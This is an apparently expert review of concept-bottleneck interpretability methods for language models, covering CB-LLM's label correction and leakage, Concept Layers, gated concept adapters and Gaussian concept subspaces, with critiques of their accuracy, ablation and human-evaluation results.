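### Accuracy with and without the correction

The black-box model for comparison is RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on the class labels. Sun and colleagues also compared CB-LLM with a combined stand-in for TBM and C3M, for which Llama3-8B-Instruct labelled the concepts in only 1,000 texts per dataset. These are the test accuracies with RoBERTa as the backbone:

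| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.12% | 93.12% | 90.09% | 98.31% |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.07% | 98.06% | 94.53% | 99.28% |
| TBM and C3M stand-in | 92.70% | 95.34% | 89.72% | 98.43% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.62% | 97.78% | 95.08% | 99.17% |

With the correction, CB-LLM comes within 0.6 percentage points of fine-tuned RoBERTa on every dataset and is slightly ahead on two. Differences this small don't establish which model is better. On SST2, CB-LLM was ahead in the workshop paper, 94.73% to 94.18%, but is behind by about the same margin in the ICLR paper. The results support the claim that a classifier with this structure can match a black-box model on these four tasks.

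Without the correction, CB-LLM outperforms the stand-in on all four datasets when GPT-2 is the backbone, and leads by more than 13 points on SST2. With RoBERTa, the uncorrected version is behind by 2.6 points on SST2, 2.2 on Yelp and 0.1 on DBpedia, and it leads only on AG News, by 0.4. Sun and colleagues' claim that CB-LLM significantly outperforms the stand-in even without the correction therefore holds for GPT-2 but not for RoBERTa.

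The stand-in did well on RoBERTa given how little concept data it had. Llama's labels for 1,000 Yelp reviews led to better predictions than similarity scores for 560,000, which suggests that each label was much more informative. The corrected CB-LLM beats the stand-in on all four datasets, but this comparison favours CB-LLM because Sun and colleagues don't report results for the stand-in with the same correction. The correction needs only the class labels and a list of each concept's class, so it could edit Llama's labels just as easily.

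### The class label inside the training targets

The correction raises accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction repairs inaccurate concept scores, and it does in cases like the "reasonable prices" review. But the correction also adds information about the class label to the scores that the bottleneck learns to reproduce, and this alone could explain the gain.

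Suppose a diner writes, "The pasta was delicious, but it cost $40 and the waiter ignored us." The five concepts below come from the Yelp prompts, but the similarity scores are invented for illustration. The last two columns show the training targets after correction, first for a low star rating and then for a high one.

| Concept | Class | Similarity | Target if the label is negative | Target if the label is positive |
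|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious food | positive | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| outstanding service | positive | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| overpriced | negative | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| unprofessional service | negative | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| unappetizing food | negative | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

With a negative label, the correction removes "delicious food", which the review states, and keeps "unappetizing food", which the review contradicts. With a positive label, it removes the complaints about the price and the waiter and keeps "outstanding service". The review's text is the same in both columns, so the differences between them come only from the label.

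A text's column of targets identifies its label, because only one class has any non-zero entries. A linear layer could recover the label by adding up the scores for each class and choosing the class with the largest total. It would classify every training text correctly as long as each had a positive similarity to at least one concept from the right class. DBpedia has an average of 34 concepts per class, so about 442 of the 476 targets are zero for a typical text, and the position of the other 34 shows which class is correct.

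To reproduce these targets for a new text, the backbone has to predict the text's class, because the class determines which concepts should be zero. RoBERTa learns the same task in ordinary fine-tuning, so it's not surprising that the corrected CB-LLM reaches almost the same accuracy. The test results are valid, since the model has no access to the test labels. But much of the recovered accuracy may come from ordinary classification in the backbone, which comes before the bottleneck and isn't interpretable.

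This is a form of leakage, because a score for "delicious food" now also includes the model's prediction of the overall rating. CB-LLM avoids the joint training that can cause leakage in C3M, but its training targets still bring label information into the bottleneck.

The effect of the elastic-net penalty on accuracy fits this explanation. In the workshop paper's RoBERTa experiments, adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points for the uncorrected model, but by at most 0.02 for the corrected one. The GPT-2 results show the same pattern. If the scores for all the concepts of a class reflect the same guess about the label, the final layer can drop most of them without losing accuracy. Cleaner concept scores could also have this effect, so the pattern is only suggestive.

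The explanations themselves are more telling. If the scores mostly carry the label, an explanation should list concepts from the right class whether or not they fit the text. Sun and colleagues print the five largest contributions for three randomly chosen texts per dataset, and several look like this:

- One Yelp reviewer praises a restaurant's food, helpful staff and reasonably priced sushi. The explanation consists of "responsive concierge service", "quiet and relaxing atmosphere", "engaging podcasts", "quick and easy setup" and "clear signage for directions".
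- A report of an 8–0 baseball win gets "sports analytics and data-driven insights" and "sports science breakthroughs" among its five concepts.
- A short entry on the composer Disma Fumagalli gets "the artist's born date", which the entry does contain, and four others, including "the artist's famous collaborations", which it doesn't mention.

The sushi review also appears in the workshop paper, for which Sun and colleagues trained the model separately. That model's explanation included "delicious food", "amazing flavors" and "welcoming and friendly staff", which fit the review, and "great warranty and support", which doesn't. The two models had almost identical accuracy on Yelp and both called the review positive, but their explanations have no concept in common. A handful of examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that an explanation can have little to do with the text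 even when the prediction is correct and the concepts come from the right class.

The bottleneck still retains some concept-specific information. The five texts that most strongly activate "the artist's born date" all give a birth date. For the AG News concept "human rights violations and advocacy", most of the top texts are about torture, prisoner abuse or political trials. The targets preserve differences between concepts of the same class, so the model can learn these distinctions. The targets don't train it to recognize when a negative review also praises the food, because the correction has deleted every example of this.

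The uncorrected accuracies, which are 1 to 5 points below those of fine-tuned RoBERTa, are therefore a better guide to how well the concept scores support the prediction. But they don't prove that the concepts' meanings matter, because every score is a dot product with the same sentence embedding. A few hundred scores preserve much of what the embedding contains, almost regardless of which phrases produced them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that bottlenecks trained on random words are still much more accurate than chance.

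One could isolate the effect of the label by assigning the concepts to classes at random and then applying the correction. If accuracy still rose to the level of fine-tuned RoBERTa, the gain couldn't come from more accurate concept scores. Sun and colleagues don't report such a test. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a later paper that uses the same AG News and DBpedia data, measures the error in the concept scores and the amount of leakage as well as accuracy.

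### What human raters preferred

Sun and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for two studies. The first tested whether concepts activate on suitable texts. Workers saw a concept's name and the five texts that activated it most, then rated their agreement that the texts matched the concept, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
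|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM with correction | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| TBM and C3M stand-in | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

The workers rated only five concepts per model and dataset, with three workers per concept, so each figure for a single dataset averages 15 ratings. Sun and colleagues also chose the concepts with the highest activations, which are likely to be among the best. The study therefore gives little information about typical concepts, or about texts where a concept is only weakly active.

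Sun and colleagues describe CB-LLM's average as 1.5 times higher, but a ratio means little on a scale that starts at 1. The workshop paper has a more useful reference point, because workers there also rated concepts paired with random texts. These pairs averaged 3.15, compared with 4.03 for CB-LLM, and a larger study with ten concepts per dataset gave 3.08 and 3.92. CB-LLM's lead of nearly a point is good evidence that the texts that activate a concept most strongly are related to its name. The stand-in averaged 2.75, which is lower than the random pairs in either workshop study, so it was easy to beat. It is also unclear what the workers compared, because Sun and colleagues name the TBM and C3M stand-in as the alternative in the ICLR paper's main text but describe the alternative as random texts and explanations in the appendix.

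The tie on SST2 may be related to the weakness of similarity scores. The texts that most strongly activate "clever and unexpected humor" include "hilarious, acidic brit comedy" and a complaint about a film that treats elbows in the face as inherently funny. The concept seems to respond to any discussion of humour, including criticism.

In the second study, workers saw a text, the predicted class and the five concepts that contributed most in each model, then compared the two explanations. They rated CB-LLM's explanation clearly better in 27.7% of cases and slightly better in 22.3%. They rated the stand-in's clearly better in 14.8% and slightly better in 13.8%, and judged the two equally good in 21.4%. Workers thus preferred CB-LLM's explanation in half of the comparisons and the stand-in's in 28.6%, a moderate advantage over a weak baseline.

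The correction may account for part of this advantage too. In a sample question from the survey, both models classify a massage customer's complaint as negative. One explanation lists five faults, including "poor customer service" and "inaccurate medical bills", though the review mentions no medical bill. The other mixes "overpriced" with "clean and inviting ambiance". The all-negative list is easier to accept as a reason for a negative prediction, and the correction trains CB-LLM to produce such lists. In the workshop paper, workers preferred explanations from the corrected model to those from the uncorrected one. This shows that the correction makes explanations more plausible, but the workers had no way to judge whether the explanations were faithful.

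### Removing "overpriced"

Because the final layer is linear, a user can also switch off a concept for every text at once, either by setting its activation to zero or by deleting its weights in that layer. Sun and colleagues call this concept unlearning. Their main example is "overpriced", which a review platform might want to ignore because people disagree about what counts as expensive.

Removing the concept "overpriced" changed 2,726 of the 38,000 Yelp test predictions from negative to positive. One of these reviews was by a diner who loved the lobster tails but called the prices ridiculous. With "overpriced" gone, the concepts "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" dominated the prediction. Sun and colleagues checked the changed reviews with a separate model trained to predict whether one statement follows from another. By this measure, 2,162 of them, or 79%, strongly implied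 that something was overpriced. In a second test, removing "unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and 313 of those reviews, or 85%, implied the concept.

Deleting the concept changed thousands of predictions, so the classifier clearly relies on it. The 79% suggests that the concept also has something to do with price, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many negative reviews in general imply "overpriced", which Sun and colleagues don't report. The result would be strong evidence if the checking model found the concept in 20% of all negative reviews, but unremarkable if it found it in 70%. Sun and colleagues also don't report how many reviews that complain about prices kept their negative prediction.

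The change lowers accuracy. The corrected model misclassifies about 2% of the Yelp test set (roughly 750 reviews). If Sun and colleagues used that model, at most 750 of the 2,726 changed predictions could have fixed a mistake, and nearly 2,000 must have gone from correct to wrong. That would lower accuracy by at least three points. A platform that wants to disregard prices might accept this, since the original labels also reflect diners' opinions of the prices. But predictions based on the remaining concepts aren't always sensible. In the "unappetizing food" test, one reviewer found the tacos bland and probably wouldn't return, but the edited model classified the review as positive because of the restaurant's clean and quiet atmosphere.

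## Small concept modules inside an existing model

Researchers can keep a working model and add a module that turns its hidden states into concept scores, whereas CB-LLM retrains the whole backbone for each task. Bidusa and Markovitch's Concept Layers (2025) are modules of this kind. A Concept Layer sits between two existing layers, so everything after it works from the concept scores. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor instead read concepts from many layers at once. Their modules don't change the hidden states passed between layers, and only the final classifier depends on the concepts.

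### Turning a hidden state into scores and back

Concept Layers grew out of a method for describing a model's embeddings without changing the model. In *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, Simhi and Markovitch (2022) run the name of a concept, such as "Disease outbreaks", through the same model that encodes the texts, and use the output as the concept vector. A text's score for the concept is the cosine similarity between the text's vector and the concept vector (their dot product after both are scaled to length one). This requires no labelled examples or training. The scores show how close the model places a text to each concept name, and the results can be surprising. For one encoder, the closest concept names to "Manhattan Project" were "City-states", "New York City nightlife" and "Theatre by city".

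Bidusa and Markovitch moved this kind of scoring inside the model. If the concept vectors are the rows of a matrix C, the scores for a hidden state h are

s = Ch

The next layer expects a vector of the usual size, so the module has to turn the scores back into one. It uses the pseudo-inverse C⁺, a matrix that undoes C as far as possible:

ĥ = C⁺s = C⁺Ch

When no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, C⁺ equals Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹. The product C⁺C projects h onto ĥ, the closest point to h in the subspace spanned by the concept vectors. ĥ has the same concept scores as h. The concept names determine this subspace, whereas other methods estimate a concept subspace from data.

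A three-dimensional example shows what the module keeps. Suppose the concept vectors are c₁ = (1, 0, 0) for "Restaurants" and c₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "Food", and the hidden state is h = (2, 1, 2). The scores are

h · c₁ = 2
h · c₂ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The reconstruction must have the same two scores as h and lie in the plane of the two concept vectors, so ĥ = (2, 1, 0). The third entry of ĥ is zero because both concept vectors have a zero there.

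The later layers were not trained on hidden states with a part missing, so Bidusa and Markovitch retrain them to match the original model's output. Retraining can't recover information that the projection destroyed, but it can teach the layers to restore whatever is predictable from what remains. For example, if the third entry equalled the first in every real text, the later layers could learn to restore it from the first.

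### Choosing concepts from Wikipedia

The concepts come from Wikipedia's category graph, which runs from broad subjects to narrow ones. The version Simhi and Markovitch used has 37 categories at the top level, 706 at the next and 3,467 at the third. Their search starts with a list of the 37 top-level categories. It repeatedly finds the category that scores highest on a sample of texts and adds some of its subcategories, until the list reaches the desired size.

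A category that scores high on every text describes the whole collection but doesn't help tell the texts apart. Bidusa and Markovitch therefore guide their search by variance gain, which favours more specific categories when their scores vary more from text to text. In a collection of sports reports, "Sports" would score about the same on every report, while "Tennis" and "Boxing" would separate them. The search can use texts from one task or produce a general-purpose list, and nobody has to write the concepts by hand. A score with high variance separates texts, but the category's name may not describe the difference that the score reflects.

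### Why an edit can overshoot

A user can change a score before the module reconstructs the hidden state, and Bidusa and Markovitch built a prototype interface for doing so, for example to reduce a bias while the model runs. In the restaurant example, someone who wants the model to ignore food might set the second score to zero. The pseudo-inverse then looks for a vector in the plane that scores 2 on "Restaurants" and 0 on "Food":

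| Score for "Restaurants" | Score for "Food" | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (unchanged) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | 1.2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | (2, −1.5, 0) |

The two concept vectors overlap, so a text that is only about restaurants, (2, 0, 0), still has a food score of 1.2. A food score of zero is therefore much lower than the 1.2 that corresponds to no additional food content. To reach zero without changing the restaurant score, the reconstruction has to move the second entry past zero to −1.5. This overshoots, so the later layers receive a vector closer to "a restaurant with the opposite of food".

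For two concept vectors of length one with dot product ρ, removing a score s₂ while keeping the other fixed moves the hidden state by

s₂ / √(1 − ρ²)

With s₂ = 2, the distance is 2.5 when ρ = 0.6 and 6.4 when ρ = 0.95. A search that adds subcategories of the same category is likely to produce heavily overlapping concept vectors, so the problem may well be worse in practice than in the example.

Large movements matter because real texts produce hidden states in only a small part of the space, and the point (2, −1.5, 0) may lie outside it. *MANCE* (2026) hypothesizes that, of two edits with the same effect on the target concept, the one that stays within this region does less damage to other concepts. One remedy is to make the concept vectors perpendicular, which *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does for image models so that users can insert or remove one concept at a time. Replacing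 c₂ with (0, 1, 0) would fix the example, since setting that score to zero gives (2, 0, 0). But the new vector would stand for whatever distinguishes food from restaurants, which is harder to name, and would no longer be the model's own representation of "Food".

### Accuracy, agreement and random directions

Bidusa and Markovitch tested Concept Layers on a six-layer sentence encoder, using 100 concepts. Across several classification tasks, the modified encoder was about as accurate as the original and mostly made the same predictions. Classifier heads trained on the original encoder also worked with the modified one, so a company that runs many classifiers on one encoder could add the module without retraining them. The experiment is small by the standards of current language models, and summarising a sentence for a classifier is a much easier task than choosing every next word.

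Agreement is a stricter test than accuracy. Simhi and Markovitch point out that two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time and agree on only 60% of the texts. High agreement is therefore good evidence that the module preserves the model's behaviour, but weak evidence that the concept names are right. Simhi and Markovitch also note that labelling each entry of an embedding with a random English word would produce a classifier that always agrees with the original and has readable feature names, but the names would give no information about the model.

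Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a similar test on image classifiers. They left the backbone unchanged, replaced the concept vectors with random ones and trained a new final classifier on the resulting scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than random bottlenecks of the same size. If the hidden states lie in a subspace with m dimensions, m or more random directions are almost always enough to reconstruct them exactly. The final classifier can recover the hidden state with a pseudo-inverse and work as if there were no bottleneck.

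They also tested pictures of shapes in different colours and textures, for which they knew the true concepts. An object detector supplied the concept labels for training. The finished classifier was almost perfectly accurate, but when they replaced its final step with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 4%, compared with 3% for guessing. The concept scores didn't measure the concepts they were named after, and the trained final step had learned to compensate.

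Concept Layers apply the pseudo-inverse explicitly and then train the later layers to match the original model, so random directions might preserve its behaviour almost as well as Wikipedia categories do. Bidusa and Markovitch don't report that comparison. Their choice of datasets adds to the doubt. Simhi and Markovitch left out sentiment classification because their Wikipedia categories don't include the concepts it needs, but Bidusa and Markovitch included Yelp Polarity, where the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative. If scores for subjects such as food and travel preserve this distinction, they must contain information about sentiment that their names don't mention.

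The best evidence that the names are informative comes from the earlier work. Simhi and Markovitch showed three graduate students the top three categories for a text, without the text itself, and asked which of two classes it belonged to. The students' majority answer matched that of a classifier trained on the original embeddings for 65% to 85% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with about 50% for guessing. Each dataset contributed at most 20 texts, so the lower figures could be due to chance. Still, the names clearly gave the students some information about news topics, which random words could not have done.

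### Reading concepts from every layer

Gated concept adapters leave the question of names until after training. In the main version, which uses RoBERTa, Ranjbar and colleagues attach a small network to each of the backbone's 12 layers. It processes a text in four steps:

1. For each token, the network squeezes the hidden state through a narrow layer and outputs 56 concept values, which can be positive or negative.
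2. A gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1, so the network can nearly switch off a concept for one token and keep it for another.
3. A weighted average over the tokens produces 56 concept scores for the layer. The network computes the weights from the gated values.
4. For each label, a further small network decides how much weight to give each layer, and a linear classifier turns the weighted scores into a logit.

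The last step is called label-wise layer attention, because "anger" can draw mostly on an early layer and "remorse" on a late one. The logit for label k is

ℓ_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_ki c_ij w_kj + b_k

where c_ij is the score of concept j at layer i, a_ki is the weight of that layer for the label, and w_kj is the classifier's weight. Each term is one concept's contribution, and there are 12 × 56 = 672 of them. A negative score with a negative weight counts in favour of the label.

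As in LICEM, the sum is exact for one text, but the weights aren't fixed. The layer weights a_ki depend on the concept scores, so removing a concept can also change how much the other layers count. All 12 layers share the weight w_kj, so the classifier must give concept 5 at layer 2 and concept 5 at layer 11 the same weight, even though they are separate concepts with separate names.

Training uses task labels but no concept labels. Additional losses limit how many concepts each text activates, keep most gates closed, reduce correlation between concepts, and make the tokens that activate a concept more similar to one another. In an experiment that removed these losses one at a time, only removing the penalty on activation size made the concepts much less concentrated, leaving them almost as spread out as in a model with no concept losses.

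### The cost on emotion classification

The most detailed test uses GoEmotions, a dataset from Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*. It contains 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. The task is hard. Demszky and colleagues' own BERT classifier had an average F1 of 0.46, and *Emo Pillars* (2025) lists later BERT-based models at 0.48 to 0.54. Ranjbar and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa reaches a macro-F1 of 0.523, so it is a fair black-box model for comparison. These are averages over five training runs:

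| Model | Backbone | Layers read | Concept losses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box RoBERTa | fine-tuned on the task | – | – | 0.523 |
| End-to-end adapters | trained together with the adapters | 12 | yes | 0.459 |
| End-to-end, no concept losses | trained together with the adapters | 12 | no | 0.451 |
| End-to-end, one layer | trained together with the adapter | 1 | yes | 0.459 |
| End-to-end, one layer, no concept losses | trained together with the adapter | 1 | no | 0.463 |
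| Task-initialised and frozen | fine-tuned first, then frozen | 12 | yes | 0.509 |
| Plain frozen | pretrained only, then frozen | 12 | yes | 0.380 |

The end-to-end model scores 0.064 lower than RoBERTa. Ranjbar and colleagues attribute this gap to the constraint of predicting through concepts, but their controls suggest another cause. Dropping the concept losses doesn't raise the score, and neither does reading from a single layer. The four end-to-end versions differ by at most 0.012, about as much as one version varies between runs, so the concept losses don't explain the gap. The narrow interface can't account for most of it either, because the task-initialised model predicts through the same interface and scores only 0.014 lower than RoBERTa.

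These two models differ in whether the backbone learned the task through ordinary fine-tuning or with an initially untrained module between it and the labels. The loss thus seems to come mainly from training the backbone and the module together. Ranjbar and colleagues used a single learning rate for the end-to-end model, of a size that suits small adjustments to a pretrained network. In a later experiment with Qwen, they trained the new parts 20 times faster than the backbone. A similar setting might have narrowed the gap on GoEmotions, though they don't report trying it. The plain frozen model scored 0.380 because a backbone that never learned the task doesn't give the adapters enough useful information.

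The results for individual emotions fit this explanation. Eight emotions have fewer than 100 test comments each, and the end-to-end model's F1 on them is on average 0.124 below RoBERTa's. These eight account for 55% of the gap. On the two most frequent labels, the difference is only 0.029. A module that starts from random values has few examples to learn "grief" from, since the emotion is so rare that it appears in just six test comments, while a module added to a fine-tuned backbone can use a distinction the backbone has already learned. Having so few test comments also makes the figures for the rarest emotions unreliable.

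Adding the adapters to a classifier that is already fine-tuned reduces accuracy only slightly. The concept losses don't affect accuracy, but in the end-to-end model they make the concepts less correlated and raise the ten most active concepts' share of total activation from 7% to 13%. A list of ten concepts still omits most of the activation, even in the task-initialised model, where the share is higher, at 30%.

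### Targeted and random ablation

To check whether the classifier uses its concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues remove some of them and measure how the prediction changes. Targeted ablation ranks the concept scores by their contribution to a label, sets the top ten to zero and runs the last step again. Random ablation sets the same number of randomly chosen scores to zero. The ablation gap is the difference between the two drops in probability.

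In one GoEmotions comment, a user laughs and says they love somebody's last name. Removing the top concepts lowers the probability of "amusement" from 0.87 to 0.11 and of "love" from 0.87 to 0.13. Across the test set, this targeted ablation lowers the probability by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 for random ablation.

A model can hardly fail this test. The ranking picks the scores that add most to the logit, so removing them has to lower it, apart from any shift in the layer weights. In the restaurant classifier, deleting "tasty food" lowers the logit by 1.80 whatever the score measures. Removing ten random scores out of 672 has little effect because most contribute very little, and positive and negative contributions cancel out. A large gap between the two results confirms that the prediction depends on the scores, which the architecture already guarantees, and that a few scores matter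 much more than the rest.

Ranjbar and colleagues say that the ablation gap doesn't measure whether concepts are meaningful, and the controls support this. Without concept losses, the gap on GoEmotions rises from 0.282 to 0.368, and the one-layer model without them has the largest gap, 0.479. If that model also has 56 concepts per layer, the test removes 10 of its 56 scores, which would disrupt almost any classifier.

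They repeated the test on the news topics of AG News, where they could also compare the adapters with CB-LLM and with HI-Concept, a method from *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023). The CB-LLM figures come from a single run.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of activation in top ten concepts | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box RoBERTa | 94.8% | – | – |
| End-to-end adapters | 94.4% | 50% | 0.395 |
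| End-to-end, no concept losses | 94.1% | 10% | 0.049 |
| Task-initialised and frozen | 95.1% | 46% | 0.426 |
| CB-LLM | 94.5% | 32% | 0.309 |
| HI-Concept | 94.7% | 99.8% | 0.830 |

All six models are within about one percentage point of each other, so accuracy gives little reason to choose among them. The ablation gaps differ widely, and the concept losses now have the opposite effect, raising the gap from 0.049 to 0.395. Without these losses, the AG News concepts are highly correlated, so other concepts can make up for the ten that are missing. The gap also depends on the probability before the ablation. Under the logistic function, lowering a logit from 6 to 4 reduces the probability by less than 0.02, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces it by 0.46. A gap measured in probabilities therefore reflects both how much the model relies on a concept and how confident its prediction was before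 the ablation, so comparing gaps across tasks or models is risky.

HI-Concept's gap is very large because its training includes a loss that favours concepts whose removal changes the output, which is nearly what the test measures. CB-LLM does best on purity, the degree to which concepts line up with a single class, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.51 for the end-to-end adapters. This result also follows from its training, because a correction step removes the concepts of every other class from each text's training targets.

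Setting a score to zero has the same problem as in the Concept Layers example, since zero may be an unusual value for that concept. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. No other constant can give a smaller measured effect, so zero tends to exaggerate a component's importance. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study of explanations for image classifiers, in which the ranking of six methods changed with the value that replaced the deleted parts of the picture. A comparison of AG News models might also change if scores were set to their averages instead of zero.

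The test would be more informative if it used the concepts' names. One could remove the concepts whose names fit "love", then remove equally strong contributors whose names don't, and check which emotions each removal affects. Ranjbar and colleagues instead evaluate the names separately.

### Names assigned after training

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each propose a name for every concept, based on the phrases and comments that activate it most strongly and on phrases that push its activation in the opposite direction. Qwen2-7B then chooses between the two names. Many of the results make sense. Concepts that support "remorse" respond to "i'm so sorry" and "regret", and one that supports "fear" responds to "scary" and "nightmare". Another has the odd name "Love For A Name", based on phrases such as "i love name", probably because the dataset replaces people's names with a placeholder.

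For each of three tasks, automated auditors rated 100 concept names on how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. To pass, a name had to be accepted in at least two of three audits. 65% of the names passed the strict standard and 71.3% passed a looser one. If the strict rate holds for the concepts that matter most, an explanation with ten concepts will contain, on average, three or four names that fail the strict standard.

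The audit found some concept names that would badly mislead a reader. An AG News concept called "Politics" had "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United" as its main evidence. In the toxicity model, a concept whose name included "Anti-Muslim sentiment" responded mainly to crude sexual language, while the phrases about identity pushed it in the opposite direction. A moderator who relied on that name would misunderstand why the model had flagged a comment.

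The audit is also an easier test than the one ECO-Concept uses during training, in which a second language model uses a summary to predict which words in other texts a concept attends to. The auditors judge a name against the same kind of evidence used to produce it. A name can fit the ten strongest examples and still be wrong about the weaker activations that make up most of the model's behaviour.

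### Toxic comments

The end-to-end adapters come much closer to their black-box model on toxicity detection than on GoEmotions. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a ModernBERT backbone on 1.44 million online comments. With the adapters, F1 on the main toxicity label is 0.708, compared with 0.716 for the black-box model, and macro-F1 over six labels is 0.579, compared with 0.594. GoEmotions has only about 43,000 training comments, so the smaller drop in performance on toxicity detection fits the idea that a new module needs many examples, although the tasks differ in other ways too. Activation is also far more concentrated on toxicity detection, where the top ten concepts account for 96% of it, so a short explanation is much more complete than on GoEmotions.

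Such an explanation can help diagnose errors. For example, the model gives "What a load of rubbish!" a toxicity probability of 0.93, although the annotators considered it harmless. The leading concepts concern negative or dismissive language, which suggests that the model treats scorn for an idea like an attack on a person.

Toxicity classifiers also tend to react to mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people. To reduce this, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the trained model and learned one multiplier for each combination of concept and label, plus a small adjustment to each label's bias. Replacing one group with another in a comment then changed the toxicity logit by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. The model got better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that don't (the score rose from 0.905 to 0.934), but worse at ranking toxic comments that mention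 a group above harmless ones that don't (the score fell from 0.970 to 0.951). F1 on the main label fell by about 0.01.

This reduces one kind of unfairness with a modest trade-off, but the improvement does not depend on the concept names. An optimiser chose all the multipliers, and nobody selected concepts about identity. Multiplying a concept score has the same effect as rescaling its weight in the final layer, so the same procedure would work on unnamed units. Where the names are accurate, an auditor could use them afterwards to see which concepts the optimiser gave less weight.

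### Filling in a missing verb

In their last experiment, Ranjbar and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct to choose from its whole vocabulary rather than a handful of labels. They gave it sentences with one verb or auxiliary verb blanked out, and it had to supply the missing token. They read 64 concept scores from each of the last 12 layers. Another network turned these 768 scores into a vector of the usual size, which the model compared with every token in its vocabulary. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way without concepts.

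| | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token ranked first | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct token in the top ten | 86.8% | 80.9% |
| Ranked first, auxiliary verbs | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| Ranked first, other verbs | 43.4% | 38.8% |

The concept path does about as well as the model without concepts on auxiliaries such as "been", which the grammar of the sentence often determines, but worse on verbs that depend on meaning. In "we do not want to ___ hateful", the missing word is "sound". The model with concepts correctly predicts an infinitive but ranks "be", "feel" and "have" above "sound".

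Its explanations are also much harder to use than the classifiers'. On average, 546 of the 768 concepts are noticeably active, and the top ten carry only 17% of the activation. The network between the concepts and the vocabulary is nonlinear, so a token's logit no longer splits into fixed contributions. Ranjbar and colleagues estimate each concept's importance from its score and the logit's sensitivity to small changes in that score. Removing the ten most important concepts changes the predicted word in 36% of cases, compared with 3% for ten random ones. The model relies on these concepts, but it only fills in one blank using the words on both sides, which is far easier to control than open-ended generation.

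## Concept subspaces in a model's hidden states

Concept Layers build a concept subspace from names. Researchers can also estimate one from example texts or train a model until its concepts occupy separate regions. Researchers in this area make three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a concept is decodable: a classifier can recover it from the hidden state. Accuracy on new texts is enough to show this. A stronger claim is that the concept has a stable subspace, so that different samples of text give the same directions. The strongest is that the model uses the subspace to produce its output, which researchers can test only by changing the hidden state.

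### Fitting many vectors to one concept

A common way to find a concept vector is to train a probe and use its weights. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how much the result depends on the sample of texts. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "village", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that don't. They then drew 1,000 descriptions of each kind at random, trained a probe on a language model's hidden states, and repeated this 1,000 times for each concept.

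Pairs of the resulting vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, which correspond to angles of 26 to 37 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so these vectors point in largely the same direction. Still, a researcher who trains only one probe gets a somewhat arbitrary vector.

The Gaussian Concept Subspace replaces this vector with a distribution. Zhao and colleagues average the M fitted vectors w_m, calculate the variance of each entry, and draw new vectors v:

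μ = (1/M) Σ_m w_m
v ~ N(μ, diag(σ₁², …, σ_d²))

Each entry of v is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on the matching entry of μ. Most tests use only vectors within one standard deviation of the mean.

Suppose three probes for "overpriced" give the vectors (0.8, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.5). Their mean is (0.8, 0.3), and the standard deviations are about 0.08 and 0.16. In these vectors, the second entry falls whenever the first rises. Zhao and colleagues treat the entries as independent to simplify the calculation, so the distribution loses this pattern. A new vector drawn from it could be (0.87, 0.45), with both entries above their means.

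They argue for a subspace because a concept may have several facets, but their procedure can't reveal them. Probes trained on random samples differ because the samples are limited, and with enough text they would converge on the same vector, however many facets the concept had. The spread among the probes therefore measures uncertainty about a single direction. To look for facets, one could train separate probes on reviews that complain about a high bill and reviews that complain about poor value. The distribution also varies along every dimension of the hidden state, so it is a cloud around one vector and not a low-dimensional subspace.

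### What the Gaussian tests measure

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two Llama-2 chat models and Gemma-7B. The drawn vectors had cosine similarities above 0.93 with one another and mostly between 0.88 and 0.93 with the fitted vectors. These similarities follow from how the vectors are drawn, though the researchers treat them as evidence of faithfulness. Keeping each entry within one standard deviation of its mean leaves about 29% of its variance. Whatever the vectors represent, if two fitted vectors have a similarity of 0.85, the similarity should be about 0.95 between two drawn vectors and about 0.90 between a drawn and a fitted vector.

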